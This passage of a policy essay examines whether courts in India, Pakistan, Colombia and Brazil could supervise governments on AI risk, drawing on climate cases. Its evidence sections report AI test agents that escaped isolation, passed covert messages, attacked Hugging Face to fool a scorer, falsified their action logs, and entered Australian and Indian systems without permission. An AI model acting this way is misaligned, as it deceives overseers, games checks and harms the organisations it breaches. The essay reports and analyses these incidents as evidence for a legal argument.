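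Brazil's Federal Supreme Court took up supervision more recently. Besides its 2022 order on the Climate Fund, it ruled in March 2024 on ADPF 760, in which political parties complained that the government had abandoned the Amazon. The judges told the federal government to carry out its own plan to reduce deforestation to zero by 2030. Most of them declined to follow Colombia's court in declaring an unconstitutional state of affairs, because a new government had already revived the policy. As in Lahore and Bogotá, the judges enforced a target that the government had already put in writing.

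### What made supervision work

In *Beyond the Courtroom* (2011), César Rodríguez-Garavito, who later represented the young plaintiffs in the Amazon case, compares three Colombian rulings: T-025 on displaced people, the health ruling, and a 1998 decision on overcrowded prisons that the court did little to follow up. He argues that rulings have the most effect when judges state the right firmly, leave the choice of policy to the government, and then monitor compliance closely through public hearings, deadlines and follow-up orders in which outside groups take part. In his account, T-025 had the most effect because the court did all of this. The ruling made agencies coordinate, brought the issue to public attention and gave campaigners a forum, although it did less for the daily lives of displaced people.

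He has a stake in this kind of litigation, but the Indian cases broadly support him. In *Vineet Narain*, the judges let the CBI decide whom to charge and watched closely whether it was making those decisions. In the 2021 bustard order, the court chose the engineering solution itself and had to abandon it.

A weakness in the evidence is that T-025 is unusual. Rodríguez-Franco and Rodríguez-Garavito (2021), in *Courts, Strategic Litigation, and Social Change*, treat it as a well-known exemplar that offers lessons for India and South Africa. But exemplars tend to be cases that a court put exceptional effort into, and supervision by an ordinary judge with an ordinary workload would probably achieve less.

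The American legal scholar David Landau is more doubtful. In *The Reality of Social Rights Enforcement* (2012), he argued that Latin American courts mostly help individuals who sue for a medicine or a pension, and that these people tend to be better off. Large supervised cases are more likely to reach the poor, but courts seldom take them on because they take a lot of judges' time and use up political goodwill. His later *Socioeconomic Rights in Latin America* examines whether enforcement has been disappointing in practice and discusses solutions beyond the courts.

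The first part of his critique matters less for AI, because protection against an AI-assisted epidemic would reach people who had never heard of the lawsuit. The point about judges' time applies in full, because a court would have to devote months of hearings to a danger that has not yet harmed anyone while prisoners and patients wait for their cases to be heard.

### Speed

AI might change too fast for a court to supervise. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber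 capability advancing?* (May 2026), using an 80 per cent success rate.

Leghari's case ran for about 29 months, from August 2015 to January 2018. The longest gap between hearings was 104 days, in the summer of 2016. The table shows how much the task length would grow over each of these periods.

| If the task length doubles every | Growth over the whole case | Growth over the longest gap between hearings |
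|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 950-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 4 months | about 150-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 7 months | about 17-fold | 1.4-fold |

On the middle estimate, if AI models could do an hour's work when Leghari filed his petition, they would have been able to do nearly four working weeks' worth when Shah dissolved the commission. Any finding the commission had made in its first months about what AI systems can do would have been badly out of date by then.

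These numbers are rougher than they look. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a model's danger does not grow in proportion to the length of the programming tasks it can do. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Two months later, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that level. The table's figures also depend on a trend measured over a few years continuing for another two and a half.

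Even so, the seven-month row is bad for an order that names particular models or sets a fixed capability limit. The last column is more encouraging, because a judge who holds a hearing every month or so, and can change the order each time, only has to keep up with a month's progress.

#### A revisable order against a fixed statute

The best argument for using a court is that it can adjust its directions as AI risks change. The Indian judges who closed the Taj Mahal case described continuing mandamus as a series of directions "calibrated to changing conditions and emerging concerns". A parliament that writes a technical threshold into a statute may need years to amend it.

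Courts can also start quickly. In Leghari's case, the court had set up a commission within 16 days of his petition. The length of tasks AI can complete would grow by about a tenth in that time if it doubled every four months. By contrast, the Pakistani government took more than nine years to appoint a permanent head of the climate authority that parliament had created.

Judges don't always use this flexibility, though. In October 2024 the Supreme Court of India barred industries from opening or expanding near the Taj Mahal without its permission. Down To Earth's *Daily Court Digest* (2026) reported that the local authority had 410 applications it could not process by the time the court relaxed the order in July 2026. The change took 21 months, long enough for about a 38-fold increase at the four-month doubling rate.

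Appeals can be slower still. The High Court in the state of Uttarakhand issued extensive directions on forest fires in 2016, and the Supreme Court suspended them in 2017. In July 2026 it set the judgment aside and told the High Court to reconsider the case, noting that nobody had been able to assess whether the directions worked.

A statute can also be flexible. Parliament can create a regulator and let it rewrite the technical rules, which provides most of the court's flexibility and adds permanent staff. A petitioner would mostly need the court where parliament has done nothing or has passed a law that officials ignore. Pakistani courts are also less flexible than they were when Leghari was decided, because of the recent limit on going beyond the petition.

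### Expertise

A judge supervising an AI case would need advisers who stay for years, and India's forest committee shows that a court can build such a body. The committee has advised the judges since 2002, and in May 2026 they gave it continuing oversight of a plan to evict people from forests in Tamil Nadu and restore the land (Nath, 2026, *A John Kennedy vs State Of Tamil Nadu*). Applications about the rights of forest dwellers and cultivators came only after that order, so expert monitoring evidently did not ensure that the judges had dealt with everyone's rights before making it.

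The revised Taj Mahal order has a more useful design, which leaves the judges to spend their time on disputed cases. Two outside experts must now attend every meeting at which the local authority considers an industrial application. If the experts and the authority agree, the authority can decide without going to court. If either expert objects that an industry is polluting, the applicant needs the judges' permission. The authority must publish its decisions so that the public can comment, and the amicus can take a bad decision to court.

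An AI commission could work in the same way, but its members might disagree so often that they sent nearly every question back to the judge. The experts would also need to report quickly. India's committee on genetically modified crops took 15 months. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 13-fold if it doubled every four months.

### Information that foreign companies hold

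Compliance reports help only if the officials who write them know what is happening. In the environmental cases they could find out, because an inspector can visit a brick kiln, count felled trees or take a water sample. The owner also usually has property in the country that a court can close or seize.

Much of the important evidence about AI is in the records of a few companies, most of them abroad. They know what their unreleased models can do, how those models behaved in tests and who has tried to misuse them. A ministry in Islamabad or Bogotá can ask for this information but has few ways to penalize the companies if they refuse. A monitor could pay for access to a released model and test it, which would be worth doing for risks that depend on the local language or infrastructure. Those tests would reveal little about unreleased models.

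The CBI case is a helpful model on one point. The judges noticed that the people with the most to lose from the investigation could get information about it, so they changed who received that information. In an AI case, a judge could likewise tell officials to report directly to the court on what they had asked the companies for and how the companies responded. A series of refusals would at least be public, and it would be better evidence than a ministry's assurance that it was "engaging" with industry.

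### Targets that someone can measure

Amazon deforestation suits court supervision because satellites measure it every year, and ministers cannot dispute the results for long. Monitoring stations measure Delhi's air pollution. Assessing the situation of displaced Colombians took more work, but researchers could ask them about their income.

Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe, so if a court orders a government to reduce it, officials can report almost anything as progress. In *Leghari*, the judge mistook reports of progress for completed actions, even though the actions were ordinary tasks such as irrigation projects and training.

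A court order on AI risk would have to rely on indirect measures that an outsider could check. Judges could ask whether a hospital kept running in a drill without its computer network, or how many hours a laboratory took to report a simulated outbreak. These tests measure preparedness, so a country could do well on all of them and still suffer a disaster. But a court could tell whether officials had failed them, which it could not easily do with a promise to "monitor developments". The tests also remain useful as models improve, because a hospital needs to survive a network failure whatever its cause.

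A judge can order a drill any number of times, so holding one doesn't give the court a clear point at which to end its supervision. To decide when to stop, the judge needs a condition that officials can meet once, such as setting up a regulator with a budget, a staff and a legal power to demand information.

### Dependence on one judge

*Leghari* moved quickly because of Justice Shah, and little happened after he ended the hearings, even though he had left the file open. The danger was worse in the Riachuelo case, where the judge had a great deal of power over contracts and, according to the press, connections to some of the firms that won them. A judge in an AI case would face similar temptations, because deciding which systems a government may buy can make or ruin a company.

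Colombia has largely solved the problem of supervision depending on one judge. Its constitutional judges serve a single eight-year term, so none of those who decided T-025 in 2004 could still have been on the court in 2025, but the follow-up chamber was still working then. A petitioner in an AI risk case would benefit from asking for a panel of judges instead of one committed judge, and for fixed hearing dates that would stay in place when the judges change.

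A permanent panel may never decide that it has finished. When the judges closed Mehta's case, Delhi's air commission already had its own statute, a chairperson and five years of experience, but the judges still opened five new cases.

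## What could a court order in a country that does not build the most advanced AI?

Most of the leading AI models come from American and Chinese companies, and a judge in Lahore, Bogotá or Delhi has no power over what those companies train at home. When Indian media houses sued OpenAI over copyright, the company replied that it had no servers in India and that Indian courts should not hear the case, according to Dawn's *India's finance ministry asks employees to avoid AI tools like ChatGPT, DeepSeek*. India was OpenAI's second-largest market, and an Indian judge would have even less basis for acting on a petition about an unreleased model in California. American law would not help the petitioner much, since no federal law in the United States regulates these models.

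### Adaptation to AI

In *Leghari*, Justice Shah responded to polluters beyond his reach by turning to adaptation. A court that took the same approach to AI would order measures that make the country less vulnerable. Public hospitals would have to be able to treat patients while their computer network was down, and electricity companies would have to be able to run the grid by hand. Laboratories would need to recognise unusual outbreaks quickly, and the government would need someone on duty to respond if an AI system broke into a ministry.

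These orders suit a judge because the people who must carry them out are in the country and mostly work for the state. The work is worth doing even if fears of an AI catastrophe are exaggerated, because criminals also attack hospitals and epidemics start without AI. A government lawyer who disputes the danger of AI would still struggle to argue against protecting hospitals from shutdowns.

Adaptation is a reasonable remedy for AI-assisted epidemics and cyberattacks, but a poor one for loss of control. Unlike the climate, AI agents can change their methods to get around defences. Asymmetric Security, a company that examined what OpenAI's agents had done on Australian government sites and elsewhere, found that their techniques changed within days, while those of human criminals change over months or years, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Agentes da OpenAI fora de controle tentaram apagar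 rastros de suas ações*. Adaptation may also be impossible in some of the feared disasters. If an AI system escaped human control and was much more capable than the people trying to stop it, defences such as spare generators would not help for long.

The companies creating the risk are much easier to identify than the polluters in climate cases, because only a few train the most capable models. An order that dealt only with adaptation to AI would leave these companies out, so a petition should also ask what the government has demanded of them.

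### Where India and Brazil differ

Pakistan and Colombia mostly use foreign-built AI, but an Indian court could also act on the computing power that the government's IndiaAI Mission arranges for developers. Aryan's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* reported that by October 2026 the mission had arranged for companies to supply more than 38,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that AI models run on, at about 115 rupees an hour. The largest American developers use far more, and India imports the chips, as Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* points out. But the state chooses the suppliers and can set conditions, so a judge could order the IT ministry to require safety testing from anyone who trains a powerful model on these chips. The developer would probably be a company within the jurisdiction of Indian courts.

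The Indian state is also a large customer for AI. It plans to approve a list of AI models for official use, and its 2025 guidelines recommend connecting AI to Aadhaar, the national digital identity system, and to the UPI payment network (Sinha, 2025, *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*). A fault in a model built into either system could affect hundreds of millions of people. Building it in would be an act of the state, which courts review more readily than inaction. Officials also favour open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the data can then stay in India. A ministry that runs such a model itself cannot blame the foreign developer for missing safeguards.

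A new federal rule in Brazil expressly allows contractors to use AI when they operate the IT infrastructure of more than 250 public bodies. In *Caso OpenAI expõe brechas na nova regra brasileira para agentes de IA*, Queiroz (2026) argues that the incidents at OpenAI exposed gaps in the rule. A Brazilian claimant could challenge this rule in court if a political party or prosecutor took up the case.

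Brazil and India have some leverage over foreign companies because their markets are large. In August 2024 a judge of Brazil's Federal Supreme Court ordered a nationwide block of the social network X after it failed to appoint a legal representative there, and he lifted the block in October once the company had complied. A frontier developer might agree to report incidents rather than lose access to either market. But a block stops only the products on sale, so it would not have stopped the agents in the worst incidents of 2026, which were running inside their developers' own tests.

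### The evidence a petitioner could file

An obvious first exhibit is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote it in time for the AI summit India hosted in February 2026. It describes how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also recommends strengthening critical infrastructure, since developers' own safeguards can fail. Judges are used to such reports from climate cases, though climate reports draw on decades of measurements.

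#### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents.

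About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated.

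OpenAI's publications are useful because they are admissions. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the company acknowledges that its models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Its technical report, as quoted in Small (2026), concludes that agents can work together and "successfully attack hardened production environments" (well-defended systems in everyday use). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks.

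#### Medicare and the Indian companies

Hugging Face is a company, but a petitioner suing a government would want an example of a foreign developer's system harming a state, as happened in Australia. On 19 June 2026, local time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said investigators would also ask why government systems had not detected the breach. An OpenAI executive later agreed that Australia might never have found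 out without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

An Indian petitioner has evidence from India itself. On 15 October 2026 CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, announced that several AI developers had told it their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. The models had read business records, including personal data, and none of the organisations had noticed. *AI agents accessed Indian firms' records without authorisation* (Aryan, 2026) quotes the advisory. The Indian Express reported in *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* that an unnamed official had identified the developers as OpenAI and Anthropic.

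Indian officials have since publicly acknowledged the risks of AI. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said these risks had "crossed a threshold" that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*. His ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said that "existential risks are laid out far more explicitly" than before, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*. These statements might make it easier for a petitioner in Delhi to prove the danger, as official admissions did in *Leghari*.

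### The evidence on the other side

A government lawyer could also make good use of the *International AI Safety Report*, which finds that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, and that current systems are not capable enough to cause one. The report came out five months before the Hugging Face attack, so a petitioner could call its finding about current systems out of date. But the attack involved hundreds of agents trying to pass a test, which is still far from a system that nobody can switch off.

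The harm in 2026 was also limited. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records, and Australian officials rated the breach's impact as "low". Attempts on an American education database and Canada's national archives failed, according to Veja's *Agentes de IA tentam invadir sites dos governos dos EUA e Canadá*. The Indian official thought the damage in India was relatively limited. The agents there mostly used exposed passwords and settings, and CERT-In described no hacking like the attack on Hugging Face, according to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*. But the extent of the Australian breaches is uncertain, because Asymmetric Security could not rule out access to sensitive data without logs.

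The agents' motives also look fairly mild. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the main model was a research prototype the company did not intend to release. The model was running with reduced safeguards. The agents did not need to attack anyone. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes and held back only because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got them.

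One of the METR investigators nevertheless described the attack as a major warning shot in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. A reader replied that the agents might just have been trying very hard to finish their task. A judge asked to believe in a coming catastrophe might care which of them is right, though a hospital whose records disappear would not.

A government lawyer would point out the limits of METR's investigation. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, worked from transcripts that the company supplied, and relied heavily on AI tools to read them. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR wrote that the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

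Forecasts of when a catastrophe might happen are the weakest evidence. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a group of AI agents might take control of the entire internet within six to twelve months. He may know more about the subject than almost anyone, but a petition built on his forecast could still be in court long after that period ended, since *Leghari* took more than two years. Petitioners would do better to rely on what has already happened and on how little their government did to notice it.

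### One petition with five requests

Suppose that a doctor who runs the emergency department of a public hospital in Delhi petitions the Delhi High Court in December 2026. She does not claim that an AI catastrophe is likely by any particular date. She argues that the government knows AI agents can enter Indian systems unnoticed, that hospitals like hers could not cope with a serious attack, and that the failure to prepare breaches her patients' right to life. She asks the court to order the government to:

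1. disclose its plans for a severe AI incident, and the warnings it has received from AI developers
2. set up an independent expert commission to assess the country's weak points
3. protect hospitals, power systems and other essential services, and create a team to respond to AI incidents
4. introduce a law regulating the most capable AI models
5. work for an international treaty on AI safety, and adopt a negotiating position for it.

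She could file much the same petition in Lahore or Bogotá, but with less evidence of local incidents.

#### Disclosure of government plans

OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It generally left them to decide whether to go public, according to *Dona do ChatGPT diz que seus robôs podem ter invadido sistemas* (Hays and Jamali, 2026). CERT-In has not named the Indian organisations, and people whose personal data the agents read may not know it. Citizens cannot easily request this information, because the government exempted CERT-In from India's right to information law in 2023.

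In Australia, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. They show that the agency took about 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email, and that the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived. An official wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach unless both sides agreed. A court could order the release of similar documents where parliament does not obtain them.

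The past rulings are mixed. Shah made departments list the climate actions they could finish in 2015, and India's Supreme Court made the CBI report to it on the diaries investigation. But the same court did not make the government give Goswami a list of its AI systems. The doctor's request is narrower than Goswami's whole petition, and unlike him, she could drop her other requests if the judges objected.

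The government would probably plead national security, with some justification where details are concerned, since a published list of vulnerable hospitals would help attackers. Judges could let officials withhold names and technical weaknesses while still disclosing dates, the number of warnings, and the official responsible for each. Indian courts have sometimes accepted secret evidence in sealed envelopes, but the Supreme Court criticised that practice in 2023 because the other side cannot respond to evidence it has not seen. Appointing an independent lawyer to read the material would be fairer. This request has the best chance of the five in all three countries.

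#### An expert commission

The commission that Shah set up in 2015 had an official plan to carry out, but the doctor's commission would not. If the judges asked it how likely an AI catastrophe was, its members could argue for years. She should ask for a commission on questions its members can settle, such as which essential services in Delhi would stop if an intruder obtained one administrator's password, and what it would cost to prevent that. Ninety days might be enough to answer these for a sample of hospitals and power companies.

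Investigating the AI systems themselves would be much harder. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigator should find out which models were involved, what safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people and which part of their training caused the behaviour. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months and need deep access, which it had at OpenAI because the company invited it in. A commission in Delhi could ask for the records of the runs that touched Indian systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic might agree, since they disclosed the incidents voluntarily, but it could not make them hand over anything else.

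After the refusals to Goswami and Bhasin, the doctor may do better to ask the Delhi High Court to hurry along an existing body, as it did with the deepfake committee in 2024. The government formed an inter-ministerial group on AI governance in 2026, and the judges could tell it to hear doctors and outside engineers. But the group's members would be assessing their own ministries. The Lahore High Court has a more promising history, as long as the petition itself asks for a commission.

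#### Incident response and critical infrastructure

India requires organisations to report a cyber incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. The rule did not help in the cases that CERT-In announced in October, because nobody noticed the incidents. CERT-In's advisory therefore tells organisations to look for exposed passwords, remove connections they no longer use, strengthen administrators' logins and keep records of activity for at least 180 days.

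This advice gives the doctor a safety standard written by the government, which most AI claimants lack. The Delhi judges could order public hospitals to follow it, much as the Supreme Court applied the building code to schools, without deciding anything about AI catastrophe.

They could also deal with the delays that Australia suffered. An order might require CERT-In to have someone read developers' warnings around the clock, pass each one to the affected organisation the same day, and tell the responsible minister within 48 hours. Regulators could help by using their existing powers. In October the telecoms regulator proposed that phone companies report serious failures of the AI they use, including AI bought from suppliers, according to Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*. Health and electricity officials could copy the idea.

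The judges would need proof that the work was finished. CERT-In found that criminals who used AI tools returned to victims who had made only partial repairs and attacked them again on a larger scale. If the judges accepted reports of "progress", as the court did in *Leghari*, a hospital could appear safe in its reports and still be using the exposed password that let the intruder in. An outside tester should try to break into a hospital's systems before the judges treat it as protected.

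None of this would stop a well-equipped attacker with a new method, and it would do little against an engineered virus unless the order also covered disease reporting and laboratories. Of the possible requests, this one would still protect the most people. The judges in Lahore and Delhi have given orders of this type before. Colombian judges probably would too, but the doctor's counterpart in Bogotá would have to show a real threat to her or her patients, which would be harder without a local incident.

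#### A law regulating AI

The best precedent for this request comes from Nepal. In August 2017 the advocate Padam Bahadur Shrestha asked the government for a climate change law. He got no answer, so in October he petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that the 1997 environment act did not cover climate change and that officials had not carried out the 2011 climate policy.

On 25 December 2018 Nepal's Supreme Court agreed that climate change impaired Padam Bahadur Shrestha's rights to a dignified life and a clean environment. Among other things, it ordered the government to enact a law on cutting emissions, adapting to climate change and compensating people harmed by pollution, and to apply existing policies in the meantime, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *Shrestha v. Office of the Prime Minister et al*. The court addressed the order to eleven government bodies, and its full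 text, published in July 2019, listed seven criteria for the new law, according to The Himalayan Times' *Govt told to enact law on climate change*. The judges reasoned that climate change would endanger several generations to come and that a single law would help Nepal meet its Paris Agreement commitments, according to Asian Development Bank's *Advocate Padam Bahadur Shrestha vs. Prime Minister*.

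Nepal had a new environment act and a new forests act by October 2019, but Shrestha was not satisfied. About five years after the order, he brought contempt proceedings because there was still no separate climate law, and a judge gave the government 15 days to explain why, according to The Himalayan Times' *SC seeks government response on climate change law*. Although the court had ordered a law, an environment ministry official told Damase, in *Nepal Lacks Binding Laws to Address Climate Change*, that the existing laws were enough and the real problem was "a significant financial shortfall".

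Indian courts will not go as far as Nepal's. They have long held that they cannot direct a legislature to pass a particular law, and in 2025 and 2026 the Supreme Court repeatedly sent AI petitioners back to the government. The doctor's case is also weaker because the government is already writing a law. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. In mid-November NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reported that the paper might appear in December, that officials were considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models, and that a bill might follow in Parliament's Budget Session.

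A judge will not conclude that the ministry is neglecting its duty because a paper is a few weeks late. If the bill still had not appeared in a year or two, the doctor could ask the court to set a date for it, although the Delhi judges have doubted that they can set the government's timetable for making policy.

She could copy the less famous half of *Shrestha*, the instruction to apply existing policies until a law was ready. In India that could mean requiring public bodies to follow CERT-In's advice straight away, which is close to her third request. In Pakistan and Colombia a judge might order ministries to carry out the risk-related parts of their national AI policies. A claimant who asks for a new statute is likely to lose that part of the case anywhere except Nepal.

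#### A negotiating position on a treaty

Of the petition's requests, the fifth addresses the foreign companies most directly, but the judges are least likely to grant it. Courts nearly everywhere leave foreign affairs to the government, which makes sense here because a negotiator has to trade one aim against another and change course as other countries respond. If a judge fixed the government's position in a public order, every other delegation would know what the government could not give up. A judge also cannot make another country agree. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviews treaties, but only after the government has negotiated them.

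Shah dealt with foreign policy to a limited extent in *Leghari*, though he did not tell diplomats what to say at climate talks. He summoned the foreign ministry along with the other departments, and a director general nominated by its top civil servant sat on the climate commission. The commission drew up 12 recommendations on how Pakistan could obtain international climate finance, and the Lahore High Court directed the relevant departments to carry them out.

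A court could therefore ask the Indian foreign ministry to explain what it is seeking abroad, to consult the health and power ministries before it negotiates, and to report afterwards. Vaishnaw has made such an order easier by saying that no single country can write the rules for AI and that the nuclear industry shows how countries can agree on common principles. The comparison is a little awkward because India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

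A smaller nuclear agreement would be a better model for countries like India and Pakistan. Within months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that could affect them. An AI version would have required someone to warn Australia long before September. Developers might accept it, since OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The doctor could ask the court to make the government consider the idea and give its reasons, but she should not expect more than that.

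### Money that sick people need now

A Delhi emergency department has patients waiting on trolleys today, and money spent defending it against AI agents cannot be spent on nurses. Judges can make this worse, because officials tend to fund whatever a court is monitoring. The World Bank's 2026 report on AI in low- and middle-income countries advises these countries to keep investing in electricity, internet access and education, and to rely first on voluntary standards and existing laws. That advice weighs most against the request for a new law, because a regulator would need specialists whom poor countries can barely afford.

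The objection is weaker against the basic security work. Changing exposed passwords and reading an inbox cost little and also protect the hospital from the criminals who already attack it. Backup systems and regular drills cost more. The doctor could ask the commission to put a price on each measure and start with those worth buying even if AI never becomes more dangerous than it is now. If she then wanted expensive protection against a rare catastrophe, elected politicians should choose between that and more nurses. Krishnan replied to the World Bank that circumstances had changed since it wrote the report, but he did not say what India should spend less on.

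### Surveillance and censorship

Duque's government cited the Amazon ruling when it sent soldiers into the forest, and a government could use an AI safety order as an excuse in the same way. India already has security rules that weaken privacy. The 2022 directions that introduced the six-hour reporting rule also required companies offering virtual private networks, which hide what people do online, to keep customers' names and addresses for at least five years. Several foreign providers removed their servers from India. A ministry could claim that a court order to watch for rogue AI agents required it to watch everyone. Vaishnaw's wish for a way of "stopping things if they go out of control" would also worry people in districts where officials already shut down the internet during protests.

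The doctor can reduce this danger by asking for orders that apply to the computers that hospitals and other public bodies run, not to the people who use the internet. The judges could say explicitly that nothing in the order authorises officials to read private messages or block lawful content, and that any new monitoring must meet the privacy standards the Supreme Court set in 2017. The hospital should log connections to its systems and delete the logs after a fixed period.

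Even with these limits, a determined government could claim that the court had made it act, but anyone affected could return to court and show that the order did not require the action. The court should also hear from a digital rights organisation before making any order, because a doctor asking for safer hospitals may not notice how the police could use the same wording.
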